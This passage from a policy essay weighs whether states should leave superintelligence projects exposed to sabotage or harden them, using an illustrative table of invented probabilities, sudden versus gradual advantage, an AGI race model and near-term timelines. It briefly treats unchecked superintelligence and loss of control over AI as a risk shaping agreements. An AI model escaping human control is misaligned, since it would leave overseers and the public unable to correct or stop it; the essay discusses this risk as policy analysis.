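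| Case | War / unchecked superintelligence if exposed | War / unchecked superintelligence if protected | How bad superintelligence must be, relative to war, to favour exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden advantage | 10% / 5% | 3% / 15% | More than 0.7 times |
| Sudden advantage, with hidden projects | 10% / 12% | 3% / 15% | More than 2.3 times |
| Gradual advantage | 10% / 5% | 3% / 7% | More than 3.5 times |

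These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the circumstances. If advantage builds up gradually, rivals have time to respond to a protected project, so protection does less harm. If states hide projects despite an agreement, exposure loses much of its value, because the agreement leaves the projects of states that comply open to attack and does little to stop the hidden ones.

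A state could also harden its project but let inspectors in. Rivals would then be less likely to attack it by mistake, but if the inspectors found something alarming, or the state expelled them, rivals might have no way to stop the work. Iran's plant at Fordow was in roughly this position for years, since Israel knew about it but could not destroy it on its own. Such a warning is most useful when rivals have time to respond without attacking, such as by catching up or negotiating.

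### Sudden or gradual advantage

Mazarr thinks protecting projects is safe because he expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, similarly describes AI as "spiky" and the change it brings as a continuous revolution that has already begun. He thinks a better model would not outweigh everything else, because how well a society absorbs AI will also matter.

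A gradual lead can still become permanent. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes leads in AGI that bring only temporary gains from those that reinforce themselves. A company could pull further ahead each year, without a sudden jump, by using its AI to earn more money, spending the money on more chips and using the chips to build better AI. Its rivals would have more time to respond than if AI rapidly improved itself, but they would need to act before the gap became too wide to close.

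After Mazarr wrote, METR reported the faster progress at Anthropic, which makes a rapid advance more plausible than it seemed then. But faster progress inside a laboratory takes time to produce weapons, factories or wealth, so the question remains open.

Governments' expectations also affect whether an agreement would last. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal AGI programme and an accelerated one that takes more risks. Both are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first seems greater than the risks. If the risks seem greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race.

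An agreement to keep projects exposed would be hardest to maintain when governments expected a sudden and decisive advantage, which is when *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, treats it as most necessary. Fear of losing control of the AI could make the agreement last, because both sides would be less eager to win. If governments expected only a gradual advantage, the agreement would be easier to keep but less necessary.

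Governments may not have long to choose if AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. No great power could finish a deep bunker by then, and judging by past arms control, a full inspection system would take much longer to negotiate. By then they could promise restraint, store copies of models in several places, add drone defences and invite foreign experts to known data centres. Of these measures, only the visits would help a state that feared its rival was being reckless, and they would cover only the projects the rival was willing to show.
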